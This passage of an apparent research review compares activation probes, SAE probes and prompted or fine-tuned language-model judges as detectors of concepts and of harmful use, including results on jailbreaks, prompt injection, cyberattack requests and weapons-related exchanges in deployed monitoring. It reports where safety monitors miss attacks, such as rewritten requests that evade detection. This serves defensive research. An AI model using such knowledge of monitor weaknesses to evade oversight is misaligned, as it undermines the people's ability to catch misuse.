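One apparent advantage of SAE probes depended on a weak baseline. Anthropic researchers had found that SAE probes did slightly better on a dataset about biological weapons when they used each unit's highest value across all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which SAE probes beat last-token baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also gave the baselines access to all tokens, using a probe that learns how much weight to give each one. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 of the 46 tasks in the results table, so the changes involve only a small number of datasets.

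### Faults that SAE features revealed in the datasets

Researchers can look up what an SAE unit responds to, and this exposed problems that an accuracy score would not show. On one task, telling human writing from ChatGPT's, a single unit scored 0.82 but was mostly active on punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, and the probes used that last token.

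Another unit seemed to respond to bad grammar in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Many of the sentences where it did not match the label really were ungrammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." Three language models then classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority answer differed from the label for 25% of them. Some of these differences may be the models' errors, since native speakers had disagreed with only 13% of the labels in an earlier check.

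Simple baselines also found both faults. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the ordinary human-versus-AI probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it, too, was most active on punctuation. The same line about tobacco was among the sentences labeled grammatical that an ordinary CoLA probe most confidently classified as ungrammatical.

The SAE unit was better at catching label errors in CoLA. On the sentences whose labels the vote had overturned, it was more accurate than a probe using 128 units, which was more accurate than logistic regression. But all three had about the same accuracy overall, so the single unit was no better at judging grammar and must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

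The search through the units also showed that some automatic descriptions were misleading. One unit identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was about names of researchers and scientific authors. Searching the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed this unit, just as the plain SAE method in AxBench often missed the best unit.

### Harmful requests and personal data

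In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a larger gap on a more practical task, recognising harmful intent in users' messages. They trained probes for this task, then tested them on other datasets and on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The tests included harmless requests about harmful text, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters.

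Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on new datasets and jailbreaks. A single SAE unit couldn't fit even the training set. About 20 units could, and they did well on similar texts but distinctly worse on the new datasets and jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations also generalised worse than one trained on the original activations, even though it could use every entry. So part of the problem is that the SAE discards information, whichever units the probe selects. The SAE had helped to clean the training data by revealing formatting differences between harmful and harmless prompts, which may have made the ordinary probes look better.

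The best case for SAE probes in detection comes from Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes probes that find names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to Rakuten's AI agent. Goodfire trained the probes on synthetic messages, for privacy reasons, and tested them on real ones. SAE probes found more of the personal data in the real messages than probes on raw activations did, including probes that learned how much weight to give each token. The SAE probes were also less affected when some training labels were wrong.

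Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from earlier ones. The shift from synthetic to real data may have been larger than in earlier work, the SAE had fewer units relative to the size of the activations, and the probes labelled individual tokens instead of whole texts. Much of the data was also in Japanese. With English data alone, SAE probes had no advantage even on messages like those in training. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each item, and did better when partial matches counted. SAE probes can therefore beat ordinary probes when the data shifts, but this is one task, and Goodfire had a commercial interest in the result.

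### Detection results from 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen's May 2026 paper, a self-described partial rebuttal of AxBench, is about steering. It uses detection only to choose SAE units. Jørgensen and Hansen measure the share of a post's tokens on which a unit is active, predict a tag such as "baseball" when that share passes a threshold, and compare the predictions with the tags that users chose. They score the match with an F1 adjusted as if only one post in a thousand had the tag, so false alarms lower the score sharply. They do not compare the selected units with probes as detectors, so their success in steering is not evidence against the results of Kantamneni and colleagues.

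Other work from 2026 does test detection. Rumbelow's dictionary came close to DiffMean and the probe on AxBench but did not beat them. The software agent in *Retrieval is Enough* detected ten AxBench concepts better than the SAE units whose descriptions defined them, with the largest gap on hard negatives. The modified SAE in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* did no better than a standard one on the 113 tasks when probes used one, two or five units. *Beyond SAEs* proposes a dictionary that changes less between training runs and finds that it performs about as well as the strongest SAEs on the same tasks.

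*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable result for sparse features, and argues that the idea is sound but SAEs carry it out badly. A model can represent more concepts than an activation has entries, as long as only a few are present at a time. The concepts' directions then overlap, so a dot product picks up interference from other concepts. The paper estimates that recovering a million concepts with 100 present at once takes about 920 entries with a suitable nonlinear method, but about 20,000 with a linear one.

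They tested this on simulated activations with known directions, using combinations of concepts that had not occurred in training. A method given these directions, which searched for the best sparse explanation of each activation, predicted a concept with about 97% accuracy. SAEs did much worse, and running the same search on the directions an SAE had learned didn't help much, so the learned directions were the main problem. A classical algorithm that learns its own dictionary beat linear probes by 92% to 83% when there were up to 500 concepts, but fell behind with thousands.

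On real activations the differences were small. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each method's output, using eight text-classification datasets. For Gemma 2 2B, the average accuracy was 94.63% with SAE features, 95.62% with raw activations and 95.79% with the classical algorithm, which beat raw activations on six datasets. For Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, SAE features and raw activations tied at 92.21% and the algorithm scored 92.38%. The algorithm's gains of about 0.2 points over raw activations show that sparse features needn't reduce accuracy. But the test texts resembled the training texts, so the experiment didn't test new combinations of concepts, where the theory predicts the main advantage.

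### Are SAEs better suited to discovery?

Some researchers think that comparisons with probes test SAEs on the wrong task. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) distinguish acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. A researcher who wants to detect happy tweets already has the concept "happy" and can use labelled examples to find a direction for it. A researcher who wants to know why certain headlines get more clicks doesn't have a concept to train a probe on. An SAE can supply thousands of candidates, and the researcher can check which ones predict clicks. One might be "surprise", a familiar concept that the researcher didn't know was relevant. Peng and colleagues don't claim that SAEs are useful only for discovery, and they point to a growing number of positive results with known concepts.

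Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, objected to the DeepMind team's interpretation for a different reason. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into understandable concepts, its probes might not generalise better, because a classifier does not necessarily improve by depending on only a few concepts. Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the units to decide which ones a probe may rely on. The experiment with descriptions of the top eight units was close to this test, but it used language models instead of people, and the gains were modest.

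Neel Nanda, who worked on both negative studies, replied that he would have accepted SAE probes that were slightly worse. He took a large gap on harmful intent as a sign that either the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts or harmful intent isn't a single concept inside the model. He agreed that most of the impressive uses of SAEs so far involve discovery.

The faulty datasets provide a small test of discovery, in which the SAE's advantage was convenience. Subhash and Josh found that SAE units made problems considerably easier to spot, since tools for browsing the units already existed. They also expect their baseline to miss a misleading cue that is only the second or third most important, because an ordinary probe merges everything into one direction while an SAE lists the units separately. They suggest a benchmark that gives researchers a short time to investigate a problem, on which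 SAEs might do better.

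## How strong a baseline is asking a language model?

Prompting came within 0.013 AUROC of the best detector in AxBench, but the model rating the texts was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, while the other methods read activations from Gemma 2. Researchers use "prompting" both for asking an outside model, as AxBench did, and for asking the model whose activations the probe reads. Probes trained on plenty of labelled examples from the same source as the test texts have usually beaten that model's own answers, by an average of 0.046 AUROC in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*. Part of that lead probably comes from the labels, though, and the model's answers vary a good deal with the prompt.

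### Outside judges and own answers

For someone deciding whether to use activations at all, the relevant baseline is a separate language model prompted to judge the text. Comparing a model's activations with its own answers tests whether the activations contain information about the text that the answers leave out. AxBench can't settle that because it didn't prompt Gemma, the model whose activations it used, to say whether a concept was present.

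GPT-4o-mini also had an advantage as a judge because it had written the positive texts and hard negatives from the same descriptions. The trained detectors had to learn its interpretation of each description from labelled texts.

The judge's average AUROC ranged from 0.910 to 0.943 across AxBench's four columns, even though it doesn't use activations from any layer. Most of this variation must come from the texts, which differ between columns. The 0.033 range is larger than the gap between prompting and DiffMean, so differences between columns for the other methods may have as much to do with the texts as with the layer.

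### Turning an answer into a score

Wu and colleagues had the judge write a short explanation before its rating, and a program then extracts the rating. Ties between ratings can lower the AUROC. Suppose a judge's confidence that a concept is present is 0.95, 0.60 and 0.40 for three positive texts, and 0.35, 0.10 and 0.02 for three negative ones. Every positive is above every negative, so the AUROC is 1. Now suppose the judge has to answer 0 when its confidence is below one third, 2 when it is above two thirds, and 1 in between. The positives get 2, 1 and 1, and the negatives get 1, 0 and 0. Of the nine pairs of a positive and a negative text, seven are still in the right order and two are tied, so the AUROC falls to (7 + 2 × ½) / 9, or 0.89.

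The loss from using the rating scale depends on how well the judge's finer-grained confidences ranked the texts. If the judge's confidence in the first negative had been 0.50, that text would have ranked above one of the positives, and the AUROC would have been 0.89 with or without the rating scale.

A plain yes-or-no verdict is coarser still. With only two possible scores, the AUROC reduces to

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{TPR} + (1 - \text{FPR})}{2}$$

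so a judge that flags 90% of the positives and 4% of the negatives gets 0.93, however much it knows about which of the flagged texts are clearer cases.

Research on judging the quality of answers suggests that ties reduce accuracy. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares single ratings with the mean of the judge's probability distribution over all ratings. The mean was more accurate, but only because the single ratings tied so often; where they didn't tie, the two were about equally accurate. Expanding the rating scale from 9 levels to 99 removed most of the ties for most of the single-rating methods and brought their accuracy close to the mean's, but it didn't help the method that takes the most likely rating.

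*TrustJudge* (2025) explains why the mean rating retains more information than the most likely rating. Suppose a judge gives one text a 2 with probability 0.9 and a 1 otherwise, and another text a 2 with probability 0.6 and a 0 otherwise. The most likely rating is 2 for both, but the means are 1.9 and 1.2.

Sampling also adds noise. AxBench's judge ran at a temperature of 1.0, so it drew each word at random according to the model's probabilities. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated each answer ten times at a lower temperature of 0.7, and at least one rating in five differed from the most common one. The effect on AxBench may be smaller, because whether a concept is present is often clearer than how good an answer is.

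Anyone with access to the judge's output probabilities can avoid both problems. Before choosing a next token, a model gives every possible token a raw score, or logit. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, subtract the logit for "No" from the logit for "Yes". *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* uses the probability of "yes" as a share of the two answers' combined probability, adding up variants such as "Yes" and "YES". With one token for each answer, this is the logistic function of the logit difference:

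$$\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}})}}$$

Logits of 14 and 12 would give 0.88. The two scores always put texts in the same order, so they have the same AUROC.

A model might also decline to answer. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that refusals were common when they asked models whether a conversation was high-stakes, meaning that it could lead to serious harm. They therefore wrote both possible replies themselves, such as "high-stakes" and "low-stakes", and measured how likely the model was to produce each one. If ℓ is the sum of the log-probabilities of a reply's tokens, the score is

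$$p = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{high}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{high}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{low}}}}$$

This applies the yes-or-no formula to whole phrases instead of single tokens. It produces a score even when the model would have written something other than those phrases.

The score may compare two replies that the model was very unlikely to give, which could be a weakness. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) shows how much the likelihood of such replies depends on the prompt. For Llama 3.1 on movie reviews, the words "negative" and "positive" received scores of about 0.006 and 0.019 after a minimal prompt, and 0.23 and 0.30 after a prompt with instructions.

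### Asking the question and then probing

Researchers can also ask the model about the concept and then probe its activations. Tillman and Mossing, both at OpenAI, call this prompted probing. They place a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text and record the activation at the last token, just before the model answers. They train a logistic regression on these activations.

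Using a prompted probe is similar to reading the model's own answer. A model computes each token's logit as the dot product of its final activation, after rescaling, with a fixed vector for that token. The difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits is therefore also a dot product with a direction, which the model's original training determined. A prompted probe uses labelled examples to choose a new direction, usually at an earlier layer. Tillman and Mossing got the best results about three quarters of the way through the model.

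They tested a version of GPT-4o on four tasks:

- harassment and violence, in 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand
- hallucination, in 10,000 of the model's own answers to SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI chose because GPT-4o found them hard
- sentiment, in about 10,000 movie reviews

For hallucination, they sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions the model always got right or always got wrong. They used a fifth of each dataset for testing, which was 522 passages for each of the two moderation tasks and about 2,000 answers for hallucination.

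Prompted probes needed the fewest labels, and their lead over ordinary last-token probes shrank as the training set grew. The model's own answer, which used no labels, was a strong baseline, but both kinds of probe could beat it with enough training data. On hallucination, every kind of probe was far better than the model's own answer. When Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English and tested them on other languages, or trained and tested them on different text formats, prompted probes generalised at least as well as ordinary ones in all four comparisons.

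Tillman and Mossing also trained a classifier on the prompted probe's output combined with the model's own answer (the "Yes" minus "No" difference). It did little better than the stronger of the two alone, so on these tasks they seem to contain much the same information. LAT, which had beaten prompting on Llama 2, did no better than the model's own answer here. Tillman and Mossing suggest that this is because GPT-4o is better at answering than Llama 2 was.

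Tillman and Mossing's results were more favorable to SAE probes than those of Kantamneni and colleagues. SAE probes that used each unit's highest value in the text generally beat ordinary probes. But the ordinary probes used only the last token, and Kantamneni and colleagues had found that much of this advantage disappeared when the baseline could use every token. Tillman and Mossing also tried using the average and the maximum of the raw activations, both of which made ordinary probes worse, but they did not try a probe that learns how much weight to give each token.

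The position of the question affects the cost. If it comes before the text, the model has to process the whole text again for each concept. If it comes after the text, the model can process the text once and reuse the result, because each token's activations depend only on earlier tokens. For *N* concepts, the added costs are roughly

$$C_{\text{before}} = N \,(C_{\text{text}} + C_{\text{question}}), \qquad C_{\text{after}} = C_{\text{text}} + N \, C_{\text{question}}$$

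For a 500-token text and ten concepts, each with a 40-token question, the model processes 5,400 tokens if it rereads the text for every question, but 900 if it reads the text once and reuses that computation. Reuse requires putting the question after the text, which worked almost as well as putting it at both ends. A prompted probe then takes about as much compute as the model's own answer, while an ordinary probe doesn't need to process the questions.

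It is less certain that asking the question improves the activations in general. *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* (2025) reports that prompts relevant to the task did not consistently improve probe performance. One possible explanation, according to the paper, is that its models had much less pretraining than current ones.

### Company reports: a probe against four models' own answers

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* has the most detailed figures on models' own answers. It uses sentences from company reports and news articles, which three experts had labelled for environmental, social and governance (ESG) content. Each topic has 1,000 sentences for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing. The researchers trained a linear classifier on nearly every layer of a model and a logistic regression to combine the results. They compared this probe with the answers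 that Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and 14B, and Gemma 4 31B gave when asked directly.

The probe had higher accuracy and AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and topic. After correction for multiple tests, the difference was significant in nine combinations for accuracy and eight for AUROC. Averaged over the four models, the results were:

| Topic | Own answer, accuracy | Probe, accuracy | Own answer, AUROC | Probe, AUROC |
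|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.908 | 0.944 | 0.975 | 0.985 |
| Social | 0.818 | 0.902 | 0.896 | 0.961 |
| Governance | 0.805 | 0.868 | 0.842 | 0.905 |

Some of the accuracy gap comes from the threshold. The model's own answer counts as "yes" whenever "yes" is more probable than "no", while the probe's cut-off is set in training. On environmental sentences, Llama's own answer was 7.4 percentage points less accurate than the probe, but its AUROC was only 0.014 lower, so it ranked the sentences nearly as well but had a poorly placed threshold. On governance sentences, Gemma answered "yes" too often, and about half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Its accuracy was 75.6%, about what it would have scored by always answering "no", since about three quarters of the sentences were negative.

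The researchers conclude that the activations contain information that doesn't appear in the models' answers. That may be true, but the probe was also trained on 1,000 labels, which show how the experts decided borderline cases. For example, the experts gave a negative environmental label to a sentence about building a business that is "economically, socially and environmentally conscious". A careful reader with only a short definition could easily have given it a positive one.

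A classifier based on weighted word counts supports this second explanation. Its AUROC was 0.943 on social sentences and 0.894 on governance sentences, while the best of the four models' own answers reached 0.937 and 0.861. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers cross-validated the word-count classifier on all 2,000 sentences. Still, the classifier's advantage must come largely from the labels, so some of the probe's advantage probably does too. On environmental sentences, where the label boundary may be more obvious, all four models' own answers scored higher than the word-count classifier.

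The prompts also favored the probe. For the probe, the researchers compared several prompts by cross-validated accuracy on all 2,000 sentences, including the test sentences. For the model's own answer, they used one prompt per topic, reused from their experiments with concept vectors. The environmental prompt asked whether a sentence had "ESG Environmental content" without defining the term, while two of the four probes used a prompt that mentioned sustainability and climate impact.

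These were prompted probes, because the sentences came with a prompt. In a separate test on governance, a last-token probe was 82.6% to 83.4% accurate across three models when given the bare sentence, and 85.8% to 87.8% accurate with the best of seven prompts. Qwen 3 8B's own answers were 84.2% accurate, so a probe on the bare sentence would not have beaten them.

### Wording, examples and the size of the judge

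McKenzie and colleagues put more effort into their prompts. They wrote four templates that differed in whether the instructions came before or after the conversation and whether the model chose between phrases, single words or letters. For each model, they picked the template with the highest average AUROC on development data. No template was best for every model, and the choice mattered most for smaller models.

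They also tried having the models reason in writing before giving a verdict. The table shows average AUROCs over six test datasets.

| Judge | Choice between two written replies | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.766 | 0.544 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.916 | 0.901 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.970 | 0.928 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.713 | 0.597 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.908 | 0.959 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.945 | 0.955 |

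Size made a large difference within each family, particularly between the 1B models and the next size up, so it is risky to assume that Gemma 2 2B could have matched GPT-4o-mini in AxBench. But the largest model in the ESG study, Gemma 4 31B, had the lowest own-answer accuracy on both social and governance sentences.

Reasoning clearly helped only Gemma 3 12B. The smallest models often failed to give a verdict that a program could read, which made 77% of Llama 3.2 1B's replies and 35% of Gemma 3 1B's invalid. McKenzie and colleagues did little to optimise the reasoning prompts, so their results probably understate what reasoning can do.

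The paper is inconsistent about its prompting results. Elsewhere it gives averages over the six datasets of 0.877 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.929 for the 70B model. The 8B model's probe scored 0.887, which is better than prompting on these figures but worse on the other set. The 70B model's probe scored 0.916, which is worse than prompting on both.

Tillman and Mossing put between 1 and 32 labelled examples in the prompt, but this didn't help. On harassment and violence, the model's own answers tended to get worse as they added more. Many of the passages were hundreds of tokens long, and the very long prompts that resulted may have hurt the model's performance. Tillman and Mossing caution that better prompts or other data might change the result.

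### What a fair prompting baseline would need

Tillman and Mossing found that probes could beat the model's own answer, while McKenzie and colleagues found that the 70B model's probe did so only after training on examples from the same sources as the test datasets. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the difference to having tested their probes on data quite different from the synthetic conversations used for training, and to having optimised their prompts much more than Tillman and Mossing did. Tillman and Mossing agree that their results probably understate how well prompting works, because they put little work into the prompts and didn't let the model reason first.

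A fair comparison should therefore put similar effort into the prompted judge and the activation-based method. The judge should get the definition that the human annotators used, and its score should be continuous where output probabilities are available. Researchers should choose the prompt on development data, as McKenzie and colleagues did, and report how often the judge gives no usable verdict.

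The labels are harder to equalise. If a probe is trained on 1,000 labels, researchers should at least be able to use the same 1,000 to choose the judge's wording and threshold. They could also read the sentences the judge gets wrong and rewrite the definition to match the experts' decisions. Setting a threshold would improve accuracy but not AUROC, so it wouldn't change the 0.046 gap in the ESG study. A better definition might narrow that gap, but the study didn't test one.

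## How do probes compare with language-model classifiers for detecting harmful use?

Probes detect harmful use about as well as small and medium-sized language-model classifiers, and they need tens of thousands to millions of times less computation. The best language-model classifiers usually make fewer errors than probes. But the two tend to make different errors, so a system that runs a probe on everything and a language model on a few cases can do better than either alone. Google and Anthropic now use probes to monitor their models.

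### What a probe costs to run

The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so a linear probe adds only a dot product, which takes about two operations per entry. A separate language model has to process the text from the beginning, and it uses nearly all of its parameters in one multiplication and one addition per token. If the monitored model has *L* layers with *d* entries per activation, and the separate model has *N* parameters, the costs per token are roughly

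$$C_{\text{probe}} = 2Ld, \qquad C_{\text{model}} = 2N$$

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to Google's Gemma 3 models. It lists the 27B version with 46 layers and 4,096 entries per activation, so a probe on all layers needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate 4B model needs about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many. McKenzie and colleagues list the 27B model with 62 layers and 5,376 entries, which would raise the probe's total to about 667,000 operations, still only about 1/12,000 of the separate model's.

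Reading a single layer takes even less compute. McKenzie and colleagues count 16,384 operations per token for their probe on Llama 3.3 70B and 16 billion for running a separate Llama 3.1 8B, which is how they arrive at their figure of a millionth of the compute.

These estimates leave out training. They also assume that whoever runs the detector is already running the monitored model. Otherwise, running Llama 3.3 70B just to get its activations would take more compute than classifying the text with the 8B model.

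A separate classifier is expensive for a company with a lot of traffic. In a 2025 post on its alignment blog, Anthropic estimated that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. A separate classifier can also delay the reply. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) cites measurements of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for separate safety classifiers. It reports that its own probe ran in under a millisecond, while the model typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate its answer.

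### A probe against prompted judges

McKenzie and colleagues asked whether a probe trained on artificial messages would work on quite different texts. The probe was trained to detect high-stakes conversations, a broader category than harmful use because it includes harmless requests, such as asking a chatbot about chest pains.

To create the training data, GPT-4o first described pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then wrote messages that people in those situations might send. The roughly 8,000 messages vary in language, tone, length and style. The researchers dropped ambiguous messages and those that depended on giveaway words such as "minor" or "trivial". They report that a bag-of-words classifier could label 88.9% of the training data correctly.

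The six test datasets came from other sources, and each had 86 to 2,984 texts. They include harmful requests to a chatbot, conversations in which a model uses software tools, medical reports and statements about mental health. GPT-4o labelled these too, and the researchers again removed ambiguous cases and kept equal numbers of high- and low-stakes texts.

The probe read layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers and had an average AUROC of 0.916. It beat the 1B models, whether prompted or fine-tuned, and a fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B. It beat or matched a prompted Llama 3.1 8B, depending on which of the paper's two sets of prompting results is right. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and the larger prompted models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, outperformed the probe.

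The results behind the average differ widely between datasets. McKenzie and colleagues kept two datasets out of development entirely. On one, a multilingual collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers, the probe beat every judge except Llama 3.3 70B. On the other, the mental health statements, it did worse than every judge, and the researchers don't know why.

A classifier based on weighted word counts did far worse than the probe on the outside datasets, so the probe had learned more than vocabulary. Single words could still mislead the probe, which flagged a harmless message about using an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but not the same message without the word "emergency". At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe found fewer than half of the high-stakes texts.

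As in the ESG study, the probe probably benefited because its training labels and the test labels came from the same source, in this case GPT-4o. Human annotators mostly agreed with GPT-4o's labels, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

### Gemini: the ranking depends on the price of a missed attack

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower kind of misuse, requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These are hard to separate from legitimate requests because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers.

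The researchers trained their probes on 3,175 prompts and compared them with three Gemini models prompted to classify each request. All nine test sets differed in some way from the training data. Two contained ordinary traffic, two contained harmless security questions as hard negatives, and five contained attacks.

To compare classifiers by a single number, Kramár and colleagues averaged the error rates with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 2 for false positives on hard negatives and 5 for missed attacks. Their published results match the formula

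$$E = \frac{50\,F_{\text{ordinary}} + 2\,F_{\text{hard}} + 5\,M}{57}$$

where each *F* is the average false positive rate for that kind of text and *M* is the average share of attacks missed. One extra percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. The researchers chose this because real attacks are very rare, so even a small false positive rate on ordinary traffic would affect many innocent users.

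The table below averages the published error rates within each group.

| Classifier | False positives, ordinary traffic | False positives, hard negatives | Missed attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 16.9% | 11.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 9.9% | 19.0% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 1.0% | 9.1% | 16.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5% | 20.1% | 29.3% | 3.71% |
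| Ordinary linear probe | 0.8% | 9.8% | 58.8% | 6.18% |

The selected probe beat Flash Lite but not Flash or Pro. It missed fewer attacks than Pro and had fewer false positives than Flash on hard negatives, but it had the highest false positive rate on ordinary traffic, where errors matter most. It is more complicated than a linear probe because it passes each activation through a small neural network before scoring it. Kramár and colleagues chose it after comparing more than ten kinds of probe on the test sets, so its score may slightly overstate its performance.

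This table seems to conflict with the paper's summary of its results. The caption to the main chart says the probes perform better than language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and another passage says one variant outperformed all the language models. That variant had a weighted error of 2.50%, which is worse than Flash and Pro. Elsewhere the paper claims only that its best probes are comparable to these two models. The table supports that claim better, particularly as the error bars are wide.

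An earlier version of the metric, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, may explain the stronger claim. On that version, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The probe benefited because the researchers could raise its threshold to suit the lower weight. This reduced false positives but increased the share of attacks it missed from 17% to 29%. The prompted models gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so they had no threshold to adjust. Kramár and colleagues abandoned the earlier weights because the probes were missing too many attacks.

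The prompted models might have done better with more work. The researchers tried eight other prompts, but none reduced both false positives and missed attacks compared with the original.

### Fine-tuned classifiers and guard models

The Gemini study compared trained probes with language models that were only prompted. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic made a fairer comparison by training both kinds of detector on the same kind of data. The detectors had to identify exchanges in which a user gets help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

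The researchers compared a linear probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 with two fine-tuned classifiers, one built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one from an internal model about a third of Haiku's size. They set each detector's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the chatbot conversations in WildChat, then ran all three on about 7,000 exchanges in which people hired to test the safeguards had tried to get dangerous information.

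The probe let through fewer successful attacks than the smaller classifier and almost as few as the one built from Haiku 4.5. When the probe could use all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The Gemini results also show that detectors with the same false positive rate on everyday conversations can have quite different rates on hard negatives.

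Guard models are language models that developers have fine-tuned as safety filters for any chatbot. Khatri and colleagues compared several of them with a probe on Llama 3.1 8B. The probe is a six-layer neural network with 12.6 million parameters, and reads the last token's activation in Llama's final layer. On the AEGIS 2.0 dataset, the probe had an F1 of 83.5%, against 81.9% for the guard model WildGuard and 77.3% for Llama Guard 3. On BeaverTails, the probe scored 82.7%, below WildGuard at 84.4% and the best guard model, BeaverDam, at 89.9%.

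This comparison probably favours the probe. Khatri and colleagues trained a separate probe on each dataset's own training examples, but took the guard models' scores from other papers. They reported the probe's best result, 99.1% on the WildJailbreak dataset, without a guard model's score for comparison. That result also covered only the dataset's plain requests and left out the ones written to get around safeguards.

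*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) used 105,000 samples that included plain harmful requests and several types of attack, and found that the ranking of detectors depends on the type of misuse. At similar false positive rates (3.7% for the probe and 3.0% for a guard model that appears to be Llama Guard), the guard model caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests and the probe caught 64.7%. On jailbreaks, the probe was ahead by about 31 percentage points. The paper attributes the guard model's lead on plain requests to its training for exactly that task.

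The same study tested two text classifiers built specifically to detect prompt injection, meaning text intended to override a model's instructions. One flagged 99.8% of attacks but also 82.4% of harmless texts. The other had a false positive rate of only 4.2%, but caught just 8% of indirect injections and none of the harmful requests. Across four wordings of its instructions, a prompted judge caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, and its false positive rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%. Testing only one of these wordings could have made prompting look either nearly useless or very sensitive.

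### Why averaging two detectors helps

If two detectors make different mistakes, averaging their scores cancels some of them. Suppose two equally good detectors give harmful texts scores that are 2 points higher on average than those of harmless texts, and each detector's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Either detector alone has an AUROC of 0.92. If *r* is the correlation between their errors, the errors in the averaged score have a standard deviation of

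$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

Averaging the two detectors' scores leaves the 2-point gap between harmful and harmless texts unchanged. If their errors are independent (*r* = 0), the standard deviation falls to 0.71 and the AUROC rises to 0.98. With *r* = 0.8, the standard deviation falls only to 0.95, and the AUROC is 0.93. If the detectors always made the same errors, averaging would not improve the AUROC.

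In Cunningham and colleagues' weapons data, the probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's scores than the two fine-tuned classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone. Averaging the two fine-tuned classifiers, which takes more compute, helped only modestly. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which would inflate the results, but equal weights were close to the best for the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier.

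In the Gemini results, the selected probe missed fewer jailbreaks than Flash on a set of known ones (2.4% versus 8.7%), but it missed more of the requests that another model had rewritten to avoid detection (42% versus 21%).

Combining a probe with a weaker detector can improve results. McKenzie and colleagues got better results by combining their probe with a fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B than with either alone, although the 1B model was worse than the probe. But combining the probe with a prompted Gemma 3 1B, one of the least accurate judges in the study, gave much worse results than the probe alone.

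### Cascades

Averaging requires running both detectors, so on its own it saves nothing. A cascade runs the cheap detector on everything and the expensive one only on a share *p* of cases, so the average cost is

$$C = C_{\text{cheap}} + p\,C_{\text{expensive}}$$

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models. The first model used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used 1/3 + 0.10, or about 0.43, of the compute needed to run the second model on all traffic, and the first stage accounted for more than three quarters of that. Replacing the first model with a probe removes nearly all of the first stage's compute. With 5.5% of traffic passed on, the total falls to about 0.055, or one eighth as much, which matches the eightfold reduction that the paper reports.

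Cascades differ in which texts the probe passes to the language model. McKenzie and colleagues passed on the texts whose probe scores were closest to the median, and averaged the probe's and the language model's scores for those texts. When a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B processed only 40% of the texts, the cascade did as well as when the model processed them all. No cascade did better than a prompted Llama 3.3 70B on its own, but some came close with much less computation.

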